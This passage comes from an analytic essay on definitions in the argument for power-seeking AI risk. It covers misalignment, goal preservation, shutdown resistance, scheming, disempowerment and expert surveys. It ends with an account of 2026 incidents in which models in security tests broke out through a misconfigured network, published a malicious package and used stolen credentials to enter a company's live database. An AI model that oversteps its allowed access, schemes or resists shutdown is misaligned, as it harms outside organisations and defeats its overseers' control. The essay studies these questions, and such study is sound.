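| Strong | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Weak in one premise, strong in the other | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The example assumes that only agents in the strong sense would seek power, so both consistent readings give the same total. The total rises only when the reader switches senses partway through the argument. A stronger definition makes it easier to infer power-seeking but harder to show that real systems will meet the definition.

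The same choice arises with "intelligence". *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues that we cannot infer that a system has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent. To a critic who defines intelligence to include having goals, the essay replies that people might then do better not to build superintelligent AI, because other systems could be as useful without the same risks.

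### Garfinkel's objections to "planning" and "objectives"

Carlsmith had a second reason for rejecting Garfinkel's simpler definition of an APS system as one that can predict which actions would give it lasting power over its users. The definition would include "oracle-like" systems, which can generate plans but do not use planning to pursue objectives. An oracle might describe exactly how to take over a company and have no tendency to do it, so meeting Garfinkel's definition doesn't establish what a system will do. Carlsmith did like the accompanying description of the problem, that developers may need to build systems that can figure out how to seize power "but choose not to".

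Garfinkel and Carlsmith also meant different things by "planning". For Garfinkel, a system plans when it uses an internal simulation to improve its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does. He saw no special connection between planning and any particular kind of behaviour, because enough experience could produce the same policy without planning. A chess program, for example, can learn to protect its queen just by playing many games. For Carlsmith, a system plans when it decides what to do in a particular case by predicting the effects of its actions and comparing them with its objectives. Garfinkel doubted that a simple feedforward network could plan once its weights were fixed, and Carlsmith thought it could. They could agree on everything such a network does and still disagree about whether to call it a planner.

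Garfinkel was more worried about the word "objectives", which he thought leads readers to imagine something activist and single-minded. His counterexample is a couch potato who thinks about going to the gym and decides to stay in. The definitions apply to this person, who plans and understands what power would do. But if we describe the couch potato as a balance of objectives, each pursued with extreme force, building one sounds like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object without making it move, when one misplaced rocket would send it flying. Garfinkel did not think human laziness depends on such a fragile balance.

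Carlsmith agreed that a couch potato is a strategically aware planner, and added that it has ordinary objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding taxes. His main reply was that developers want something as unthreatening as a couch potato that also outperforms humans at science, hacking and strategy. He thought that if a couch potato were superintelligent, we would have to ask what happens when extreme optimisation serves its objectives. He conceded that people who are very good at science can be like couch potatoes in many ways, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without making it much more power-seeking.

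Another of Garfinkel's examples shows an ambiguity in "problematic objectives". Developers use human feedback to train a system never to harm people and never to walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that particular door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it still harms no one but sometimes leaves by the fire exit. This is misaligned behaviour by Carlsmith's definition, but it gives the system no obvious reason to seek power. Carlsmith agreed that the example was useful. He replied that the system lacks a constraint on how it acts, whereas the flaws that seem most closely connected to power-seeking are in the outcomes a system tries to bring about. He had deliberately used "objectives" to cover both, and he thought the difference needed more work.

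If "misaligned" covers other flaws in an AI's objectives as well as flaws in the outcomes it aims for, misaligned objectives are very likely, but many of them give the AI no incentive to gain power. If the word covers only flaws in the outcomes, the connection with power is closer, but defenders of the argument have to show that training produces such flaws.

### Does having a goal include wanting to keep it?

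Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes goal preservation. An agent is supposed to resist changes to its goals because, if they changed, it would stop working towards its current goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires such resistance. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is meant to hold whatever an agent's ends are.

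1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. As long as the agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it by abandoning it.
3. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, a failure to achieve it is no longer a failure to achieve one of the agent's own goals.
4. There is therefore no time at which abandoning a goal makes the agent means-irrational.

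A critic of the paper adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall, but she doesn't press it. According to Southan and his co-authors, she is rational on the first day because she is busy painting, and on the second because she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic answered that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is rejecting something she needs to get one. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this objection. They accept that an agent should normally not deprive itself of means it will need later, but make an exception when the "means" is the goal itself.

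In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way defends the view that people must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. If pressing the button is a necessary means to painting the blue wall, Marian violates this requirement as long as she intends to paint it but does not intend to press the button. She could satisfy the requirement by giving up on the wall immediately. This theory therefore does not settle the dispute, which is still about whether keeping a goal can be one of the means to it.

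Some respondents concluded that the disagreement was about what it is to have a goal. One said that if an agent doesn't care whether something happens, it isn't the agent's goal in the ordinary sense. Another used symbols to distinguish two kinds of agent. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the value that the agent's present goals give to a state, and Vₜ the value given by the goals it will have at time t. An agent might choose the plan with the highest expected value of

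Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ).

Suppose that if Marian lost her present goal, she would want only to rest on the second day. Suppose also that a blue wall or a rest is worth 1 to her while she wants it.

| How Marian judges the second day | Press the button and finish the wall | Don't press it, and rest |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has now | 1 | 0 |
| By the goal she will have then | 1 | 1 |

She should press the button if she judges by her present goal. If she judges by the goal she will have, both choices are equally good, and she might welcome a new goal that was easier to satisfy. Southan denied that the argument assumes either formula, because the argument is about what rationality permits, not what an agent will do. He also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

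If having a goal means judging the whole future by it, goal preservation is nearly true by definition. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a system that cares only about maximising a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. The system will never choose an action if it can predict that the action would alter this function and so lead to lower scores by its present standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions a related suggestion, that some tendency to take suitable means is part of intending or desiring anything. Levinstein and Rushing restrict their discussion to agents whose desires stay relatively consistent over time.

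Definitions like these make it safer to infer that a system with a goal will keep it, but they leave open whether AI systems will have such goals. One respondent argued that they probably will, because humans roughly have them, current AI systems seem to have them a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. Southan found this plausible, but noted that the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to cover any likely superintelligence, however alien, and that this argument gives up part of that aim. Carlsmith's definition does not require stability, since he says that a planner's objectives need not be constant across circumstances.

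*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies another ambiguity in arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown. In the phrase "an agent with goal G", G might be everything the agent wants or only one of several things. Staying switched on would usually help an AI system that wanted only to cure diseases, but if the system also wanted to obey its operators, resisting shutdown might set back its goals as a whole. The conclusion that it will resist therefore requires assumptions about what else it wants and how much.

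### Three definitions of "misaligned"

Carlsmith defines "misaligned" in terms of a system's behaviour, Ngo and Bales in terms of its goals, and Dung in terms of both what a model pursues and what it values. Carlsmith and Dung also compare the system with what its designers wanted, while Ngo and Bales ask whether its goals are undesirable from a human perspective. The same system can therefore count as misaligned under one definition but not another.

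| Case | Carlsmith | Ngo and Bales | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system values green tea slightly too much but never acts on it. | No misaligned behaviour | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Bob, who wants only to make paperclips, builds Fred to want the same. | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned |
| A fraudster builds a system to cheat pensioners, but training accidentally gives it a goal of protecting them. | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned |

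In a footnote in Carlsmith's report, Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to make paperclips. Similarly, an AI system built by another AI system could be perfectly aligned with its builder and disastrous for people. Conversely, the system that protects pensioners is misaligned by two of the definitions but better for the public than the one the fraudster wanted. An argument changes the meaning of "misaligned" if it uses the designers' standard to show that misalignment is hard to avoid and the human standard to show that it is dangerous.

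"Unintended" also has unclear cases, such as when a designer expects a system to seek power against the designer's wishes and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts this power-seeking as unintended because foreseeing something is different from intending it, but he admits that his way of drawing the line is not very principled.

### Thorstad's dilemma

Thorstad sets most of these differences aside and treats misalignment as having undesirable goals. He then reconstructs what he calls the argument from misalignment.

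1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents.
2. There are things that misaligned agents would probably pursue so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.
3. Therefore a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things that far.

The conclusion is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strongest of his three claims about instrumental convergence. The premises support it only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both.

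| Meaning of "misaligned" | Will people deploy many such agents? | Would they pursue catastrophic amounts of power? |
|---|---|---|
| Having any undesirable goal, such as valuing green tea slightly too much | Likely | No reason to expect it |
| Catastrophic underweighting: treating some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should | Needs a separate argument | More plausible |
| Rapid swamping: valuing a goal so much that achievable progress on it could outweigh disempowerment | Needs a separate argument | More plausible |

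Agents that are misaligned in the weak sense are likely but mostly harmless. Evidence that this ordinary misalignment is common does not show that agents misaligned in the strong senses, which would be dangerous, are also common.

The strong senses of "misaligned" differ in which value the agent gets wrong. Suppose that disempowering humanity should count as a loss of 1,000 and a gain of 50. An agent that gets both values right will refuse to do it. An agent that underweights the loss, counting it as 10, will go ahead for the gain of 50. In rapid swamping, the agent counts the loss correctly as 1,000 but goes ahead because it values the gain at 5,000.

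Even the strong senses do not make the second premise true by definition. An agent that counted the loss as 100, a tenth of its proper weight, would still refuse to accept it for a gain of 50. An agent with a swamping goal might make almost as much progress by cooperating with people, and so gain little from disempowering them.

The dilemma most damages arguments that define misalignment by goals. Carlsmith's third premise concerns systems that would seek power in misaligned ways, so it covers the green tea system only if the system's preference for tea leads it to seek power. He therefore avoids the equivocation, but he still needs evidence that dangerous systems are hard to avoid, which Thorstad asks for. The condensed version of the argument that Thorstad quotes from Carlsmith's 2025 work is more vulnerable to the dilemma, because it uses only the word "misaligned".

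### Can a slight misalignment become a dangerous one?

One reply is that training can produce badly wrong goals. In reward misspecification, developers accidentally reward something other than what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that received rewards for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat race but received rewards for points, so it steered in circles to collect them. Both systems pursued a different goal from the intended one, rather than valuing the intended one slightly too little.

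Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the rewards are right. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it, and kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where this wasted effort. Thorstad cites another case, in which an agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation when it moved to new environments.

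Developers might also fail to notice a bad goal. Garfinkel argued that feedback could produce a world-conquering system only if people rewarded increasingly terrible behaviour over a long period. Carlsmith replied that he was much more worried about people rewarding behaviour that looks good but comes from bad reasoning. If a system behaves well to gain power later, rewarding that behaviour strengthens the scheming. Garfinkel's doubt applies best to bad behaviour that people can see, while Carlsmith's reply depends on some systems being able and motivated to scheme.

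Thorstad still replies that none of these errors is severe enough. Defenders can answer that the error need not be severe if the system is capable enough. Bales and colleagues compare a highly capable system whose motives differ "even slightly" from ours to a genie that grants wishes in disastrous ways.

The strength of this reply depends on what "slightly" means. Let V(a) be the value that a system ought to give to an option a, and U(a) the value it actually gives. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε for any option. If the system chooses a because it has the highest U, and b is the option with the highest V, then

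V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The system therefore chooses an option at most 2ε worse than the best one, however well it searches, so strong optimisation cannot turn an error that is small for every option into a catastrophe.

But an error can be small for familiar options and enormous for others. Suppose a system overvalues each cup of green tea that people drink by 0.01 and correctly counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1 million. With 1,000 extra cups at stake, the total error is 10. If the system becomes able to add a billion cups by controlling what everyone drinks, the total error is 10 million, which outweighs the loss. The slight misalignment has then become rapid swamping, although the system's goals haven't changed. If the total error could never exceed 100, however much tea people drank, it could not outweigh the loss.

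Failing to learn a value could be worse than exaggerating one. If training never offered a chance to disempower people, a system might learn no aversion to doing so and never make a visible mistake. Thorstad's green tea system is therefore harmless only if its error stays small in situations not covered in training. The general claim that small errors grow is too strong, and which kinds of error remain after training is an empirical question.

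### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Thorstad's main answer to reward misspecification is that language models understand what people mean. He discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone alive tumours in order to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who also stress language models' moral understanding.

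This is good evidence against one version of the danger, in which a system does something terrible because it takes an instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about a system that understands the instruction but wants something else. Carlsmith illustrated the difference in his replies to Garfinkel. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most men who could donate sperm don't, even though many know it would spread their genes. Similarly, selecting a system for meeting a standard may produce one that understands the standard without caring about it.

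Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly tell us its plans. A well-meaning system and a capable deceiver would both be likely to give GPT-4o's answer, so the answer is weak evidence of which kind of system GPT-4o is. It is stronger evidence if there are independent reasons to think that the model could not deceive people in this way.

Moral understanding still makes the developers' task easier. Carlsmith discusses "intent alignment", the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for when a system is trying to do what a person wants. Such a system has to form a hypothesis about what the person wants and act on it. A model that understands people can supply the hypothesis, but training still has to make the model act on it. Tests that do not depend on what a model says about itself would help show whether training has succeeded. *Goal-Directed Behaviour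 and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish mechanisms that store information about goals from the mere appearance of goals.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticize the use of the word "intelligence" in a shorter argument for AI risk. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. They argue that this premise requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends.

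They also consider a defender who insists on a single meaning of "intelligence", and reply that at least one premise is then false. If both premises are about general intelligence, they argue, the orthogonality thesis fails, because a system that could reflect on its goals would seek rational and ethical coherence and might not keep an arbitrary goal. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they see no reason to expect a superintelligence beyond human control, though they accept that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage.

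Bales and colleagues suggest the word "supercapability" for being very good at various tasks useful for gaining power. If it replaces "intelligence", the premises become that supercapable systems could escape human control, and that supercapability can go with almost any goal. Both premises then use the term in the same sense, so the argument no longer equivocates. Müller and Cannon could still say that no system could be so good at strategy and persuasion without also reflecting on its goals, and that reflection would improve those goals. Defenders of the argument would have to answer these substantive claims about how minds work. If Southan and his co-authors are right, means-rationality does not forbid a superintelligence to change its goals, but it does not follow that the new goals would be better.

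The orthogonality thesis has another ambiguity, between what is possible and what is likely, which replacing the word does not remove. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says Bostrom's original paper argued against a very strong connection between intelligence and motivation. Bostrom wrote, for example, that an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation or cooperation, though members of a social species might. The essay accepts this as a reason to doubt that AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but objects that people move from it to a stronger claim and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Bales and colleagues report a similar point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, and that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will probably constrain those goals. The orthogonality thesis could therefore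 be true of possible minds in general but tell us little about how hard it is to build a safe one, the subject of Carlsmith's third premise.

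## Is permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe by definition?

Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe leaves open whether permanent human disempowerment would be one. His sixth premise is that it would be, and whether this is true depends on what the AI systems in charge would do and how much the resulting future would be worth. Some other definitions automatically count permanent disempowerment, or the loss of human autonomy, as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who adopts one of these needs less evidence for the sixth premise, or none, but the argument's conclusion then covers futures that some people would not regard as catastrophic.

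### What Ord's definition leaves open

Carlsmith takes his definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's looser version is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilisation could realistically develop. Neither version refers to who holds power. The sixth premise is therefore the claim that if AI systems permanently took power from nearly all humans, without their designers intending it, the futures still possible would be worth much less. Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future can deny this without misunderstanding it.

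Carlsmith considers several grounds for such optimism. One is that sufficiently intelligent systems might all come to pursue what is objectively right. He doubts this, and gives the example of an AI system programmed to try to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would not lead it to try to win instead, or to reduce poverty, even if it learned what people mean by "good". He is less sure whether intelligent agents would converge on cooperation for strategic reasons, but thinks it unwise to rely on this if the AI systems are much more powerful than humans. He also mentions that the systems might by default be conscious, feel pleasure or share some human values.

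These possibilities raise two questions that Ord's definition doesn't settle. The first is whether AI systems would enjoy their existence, which is a factual question that nobody yet knows how to answer. The second is whether a galaxy full of contented machines would be nearly as good as one full of contented people, which is a question of value.

Ord adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. AI systems that were moral agents could therefore fulfil humanity's potential after humans had lost power or perhaps even died out. On this reading, the definition alone does not make even human extinction an existential catastrophe. But if "humanity's potential" means what humans themselves could still bring about, the sixth premise is almost true by definition, since humans without power could bring about very little.

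Ord also deliberately leaves open how the possible futures determine humanity's potential. It could be the value of the best future still available, or some kind of expected value. Suppose that before an AI takeover there are two equally likely futures, worth 100 and 10, and that afterwards the AI systems could still bring about either one.

| | Best available future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
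| Before the takeover | 100 | 55 |
| After a takeover by systems with a 1% chance of choosing the better future | 100 | 10.9 |
| After a takeover by systems with a 90% chance of choosing the better future | 100 | 91 |

By the first measure, neither takeover is a catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that the better future is then available only in the sense that he could jump out of a window, though he won't. By the second measure, expected value, the first takeover destroys 80% of the value and the other increases it. But this measure has an odd consequence too, since learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't choose between the measures and invites readers to substitute their own definition, so his 95% applies to a family of related claims.

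### What "unintentional" adds

When Carlsmith discusses the sixth premise, he describes the disempowerment as "permanent and unintentional". The earlier premises already imply that it is unintentional, because misaligned power-seeking is unintended by definition.

The premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is more plausible because it excludes the cases most likely to turn out well, in which people deliberately hand power to AI systems they have good reason to trust. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be right, but he wants humanity to choose this knowingly. He also denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the systems they build, so he isn't treating the loss of power as catastrophic in itself.

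In his review, Garfinkel summarises Carlsmith's reasoning as being that even if disempowerment would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, it is hard to imagine an accidental version turning out better than an intentional one. Carlsmith accepted this as broadly what he meant. But this only ranks the two outcomes. If a deliberate transfer of power led to a future worth 100 and an accidental one led to a future worth 90, the accidental one would be worse without being a catastrophe. The premise also requires a reason to expect a large difference, such as evidence that systems willing to override people to gain power would care little about anything else people value.

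The word "unintentional" also excludes some serious dangers. If a small group built AI systems to seize power on its behalf and they succeeded, the power-seeking would be intended and so not misaligned, however strongly everyone else objected. Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his estimate. A reader who takes "unintentional" to mean "against the wishes of most people" would include them, and so would be judging a different premise.

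### Which futures count as disempowerment?

Garfinkel thought the report most needed to clarify what it meant by the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. The phrase obviously covered AI systems killing everyone, or a government of AI systems imprisoning or persecuting people, but he was unsure what else it covered. He found it hard to give a probability to something he could not clearly picture.

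Garfinkel asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human minds, called "ems", run on computers and dominate the economy. He suggested imagining ems made instead by training AI systems to imitate people very well. Carlsmith replied that if the ems held all the power, the answer depended on whether they were human and, if not, on how intentional the change had been. He tended to count literal emulations of people as human for this purpose. Systems that only learned to imitate people are a harder case, and no prediction about their behaviour would settle whether to call them human.

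Carlsmith then raised his own case, in which the ems gain all the power through voluntary trades that benefit both sides, although most humans would not have wanted this result if they had thought about it. He called this "kind of an edge case" for his definitions and said that it could matter in practice. People intend each trade but not the overall result. It is also unclear whether the fifth premise, which is about misaligned power-seeking, covers this case, since the humans agree to every transfer.

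Humans might also live well but control few resources. Carlsmith included futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack resources or opportunities, especially on the cosmic scale that he thinks would otherwise have been possible. He suggested that if things go wrong with AI, humans will have very little "resource-weighted influence" over the future compared with what they could have had. If ten billion people lived freely and comfortably on Earth while AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy, humans would have almost no resource-weighted influence, yet they might have more control over their own lives than most people do today. Little would have gone wrong if what matters most is how people on Earth live, but if most of the possible value lies elsewhere in the galaxy, how good the outcome is would depend mostly on what the AI systems do there.

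The fifth and sixth premises both depend on how broadly a reader understands "disempowerment". Suppose that, given the first four premises, there is a 30% chance that humans die or lose control of their own lives, and a further 10% chance that they live well but have little influence beyond Earth. Suppose also that only the first outcome is an existential catastrophe.

| Sense of "disempowerment" | Fifth premise | Sixth premise | Product |
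|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, covering both outcomes | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Narrow, covering only the first | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Broad in the fifth premise, narrow in the sixth | 40% | 100% | 40% |

As with "agent", the total rises only if the reader switches senses between premises, which here makes the estimate a third too high.

### The wording of the expert surveys

Surveys of AI researchers often combine disempowerment with extinction. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Three of the survey questions were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

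| Cause given in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The questions do not use the term "existential catastrophe", so their wording alone does not make the sixth premise true. But anyone who reports the answers as probabilities of existential catastrophe assumes that all such disempowerment qualifies. Suppose two researchers both answer 5%. The first estimates a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, and the second estimates 1% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment. If extinction is always an existential catastrophe and disempowerment counts as one in half of cases, the first researcher's estimates imply a 4.5% risk of existential catastrophe and the second's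 imply a 3% risk.

The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" narrows the question but is ambiguous. It could mean that humans lose as much power as they would by dying out, or that the outcome is as bad as extinction. On the second reading, respondents have to judge how bad disempowerment would be before deciding whether to count it, so someone who thought that life under AI rule would be pleasant would leave it out.

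People often leave out disempowerment when they describe these results. Grace and colleagues caption the answers as estimates of the probability "that AI causes human extinction". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the first question for an audience at Harvard University, refers to the original questions as "extinction-risk questions". A reader who sees only these descriptions would not know that a respondent could give a high figure while expecting everyone to survive.

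The median answer was higher for human inability to control AI than for AI advances in general, even though the first is a narrower cause. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the responses are too rough for us to infer how respondents understood "disempowerment".

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the AI Impacts survey for a different reason. They argue that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and the variety of their concerns. In 2024, they instead asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and put only 3% of the answers under existential risk. The problem of definition remains, because they had a separate category for alignment and control, with 4% of answers, so a researcher who feared that humans would lose control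 of AI might not be among the 3%. A person's greatest worry is also a poor guide to the probability they would give to a catastrophe.

### "Destroying humanity" when everyone survives

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), a philosophical paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines a simpler argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper distinguishes four outcomes over the next few thousand years. Humans might die out, or their population might fall drastically for thousands of years. They might lose their autonomy, with AI systems so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Or AI systems might hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, which the paper calls "mere loss of control". It counts the first three outcomes as existential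 risks, but not the fourth.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, turns this into an explicit definition, under which AI destroys humanity if and only if people develop extremely powerful AI systems and this development is causally responsible, in some non-trivial way, for extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy. Svarc added the condition about causal responsibility, which the original paper does not state. Under this definition, AI can "destroy humanity" without killing anyone.

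Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe by this definition if it involves a loss of autonomy, but not if it involves only a loss of political control, even if the AI systems waste the rest of the galaxy. The definition therefore settles part of Carlsmith's sixth premise and leaves the factual question of which kind of disempowerment would occur. Under Ord's definition, both cases would still depend on how much value was lost.

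The definition also leaves open whether powerful AI systems would cause any of these outcomes, which is Svarc's main concern. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will probably have goals that conflict with human goals, and Svarc replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but this alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Svarc wants a specific account of how conflict would lead to that result. Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point but reply that states keep the peace partly by deterring each other, and humans might be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

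The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that the definition leaves out a future in which AI systems take so many resources that people's lives are, on average, unacceptably bad. She thinks this could be as bad as extinction or widespread loss of autonomy. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge the omission but answer that "existential risk" has no uniquely correct meaning, only meanings that are more or less useful for a given purpose. They also doubt that the omission changes the probability much, because competition for resources that reduced people to subsistence would probably go on to kill them. That is plausible if the competition has no limit, but AI systems indifferent to people might leave them a small fixed share, so how much the omission matters depends on how AI systems would behave.

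Cappelen and colleagues also say that their estimates fit well with surveys of "the risk of extinction from AI", citing Grace and colleagues. The agreement is weaker than it sounds because the survey questions covered extinction or severe disempowerment, while the paper's estimate includes loss of autonomy but not mere loss of control. A respondent who regarded permanent government by AI as severe disempowerment would have counted a future that the paper leaves out.

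### Did the reviewers disagree about values, facts or words?

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers gave the sixth premise a high probability. The table lists some of their figures and how each would change his total if his other five stayed the same.

| | Sixth premise | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 50% | 2.7% |
| Garfinkel | 75% | 4.1% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 4.3% |
| Carlsmith | 95% | 5.1% |
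| Kokotajlo | 98% | 5.3% |
| If the premise were true by definition | 100% | 5.4% |

Making the premise true by definition would raise Carlsmith's risk estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it would double Aschenbrenner's, from about 0.5% to 1%, without any new evidence about AI.

Aschenbrenner's doubt is partly about facts and partly about values. He thought that AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned, which is a prediction about training. He added that their values might be better than human values. Assessing that claim requires both a prediction of what the systems would value and a standard for comparing values.

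Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans should have given the AI systems power but failed to do so. This is mainly a moral claim about who ought to have power. Calling the disempowerment unintentional does not answer it, because people can fail to intend something they ought to have chosen.

Garfinkel's 75% is hard to interpret, largely because he was unsure which futures counted as disempowerment. He may have used a broad reading that includes some good futures, and he might then agree with someone who gave 100% on a narrow reading. Or he may have doubted how bad the clear cases would be. One anonymous reviewer gave a figure far below 0.1%, possibly because they misread the premise.

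Kokotajlo's general pessimism about AI does not seem to explain his 98%, because Thorstad gave the same figure while putting the overall risk at 0.00002%, compared with Kokotajlo's 65%. They disagreed greatly about whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, but both thought this would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. Kokotajlo's main objections to the report were about earlier premises, so they do not show whether he chose 98% because he was confident about what AI systems would do with the future or because he thought losing power was itself a catastrophe.

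Reviewers could separate these possibilities by judging descriptions of specific futures instead of the word "disempowerment". They could say how likely each future is, whether it counts as disempowerment, and how much of humanity's potential it would destroy. If two reviewers agreed on the likelihood and the loss of potential for every future but gave different figures for the sixth premise, they would be disagreeing only about words.

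## Can incidents with real AI systems test the premises?

Incidents with real AI systems can test the parts of the premises that Carlsmith's definitions do not settle. Several incidents in 2026 are good evidence that current training does not reliably stop AI systems from gaining access they should not have when that access would help them finish a task. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems keep seeking power after a task ends, and none caused anywhere near the damage that the fourth premise requires.

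No incident can test the claim that deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems seek power, because that claim is true by definition. An incident can only show that a particular system meets that definition. One observed case is enough to show this, but a lack of cases is much weaker evidence that a system doesn't meet it. If testers run a system 300 times independently and it never seeks power, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. But a rate just under 1% would still produce nearly 10,000 attempts in a million similar runs.

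Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found many examples of AI systems exploiting badly specified rewards, but no public example of a system seeking power in a misaligned way. Whether there is a public example now depends on how we classify the incidents of 2026.

### Four questions about an incident

Carlsmith's definitions suggest four questions.

1. Was the behaviour unintended?
2. Did it come from a problem with the system's objectives, and not from a false belief or a lack of skill?
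3. Was it an active effort to gain or keep power?
4. Was the impact high?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the behaviour was misaligned. If the answer to the third is also yes, it was misaligned power-seeking. The fourth question matters only for the fourth premise, which sets a $1 trillion threshold for all systems combined.

The first question is hard to answer when a developer foresees the behaviour and deploys the system anyway. Carlsmith counts such behaviour as unintended, though he admits that his grounds for this are not very principled. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has come close to this situation. In September 2026 it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same faults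 in earlier models. However, its testing before release had not indicated that anything this severe would happen, so the behaviour was unintended even if foreseen behaviour counts as intended.

A repeat of the incident would be harder to classify, because every developer can now read the assessment and foresee the behaviour. If foreseen behaviour were treated as intended, a developer could make its models count as less misaligned just by expecting them to behave badly. Carlsmith avoids this problem because he does not treat foreseen behaviour as intended.

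### Were the models wrong about where they were?

In all four incidents, the models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

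This resembles Carlsmith's example of a competence failure, in which a system loses money because it wrongly believes a share price will rise. Anthropic first saw the incidents in a similar way, and in July called them closer to operational failures. It withdrew that description in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to what it calls biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm).

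One of its grounds is that Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Investigators showed the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly treated about 1% as signs of the real internet during the incident.

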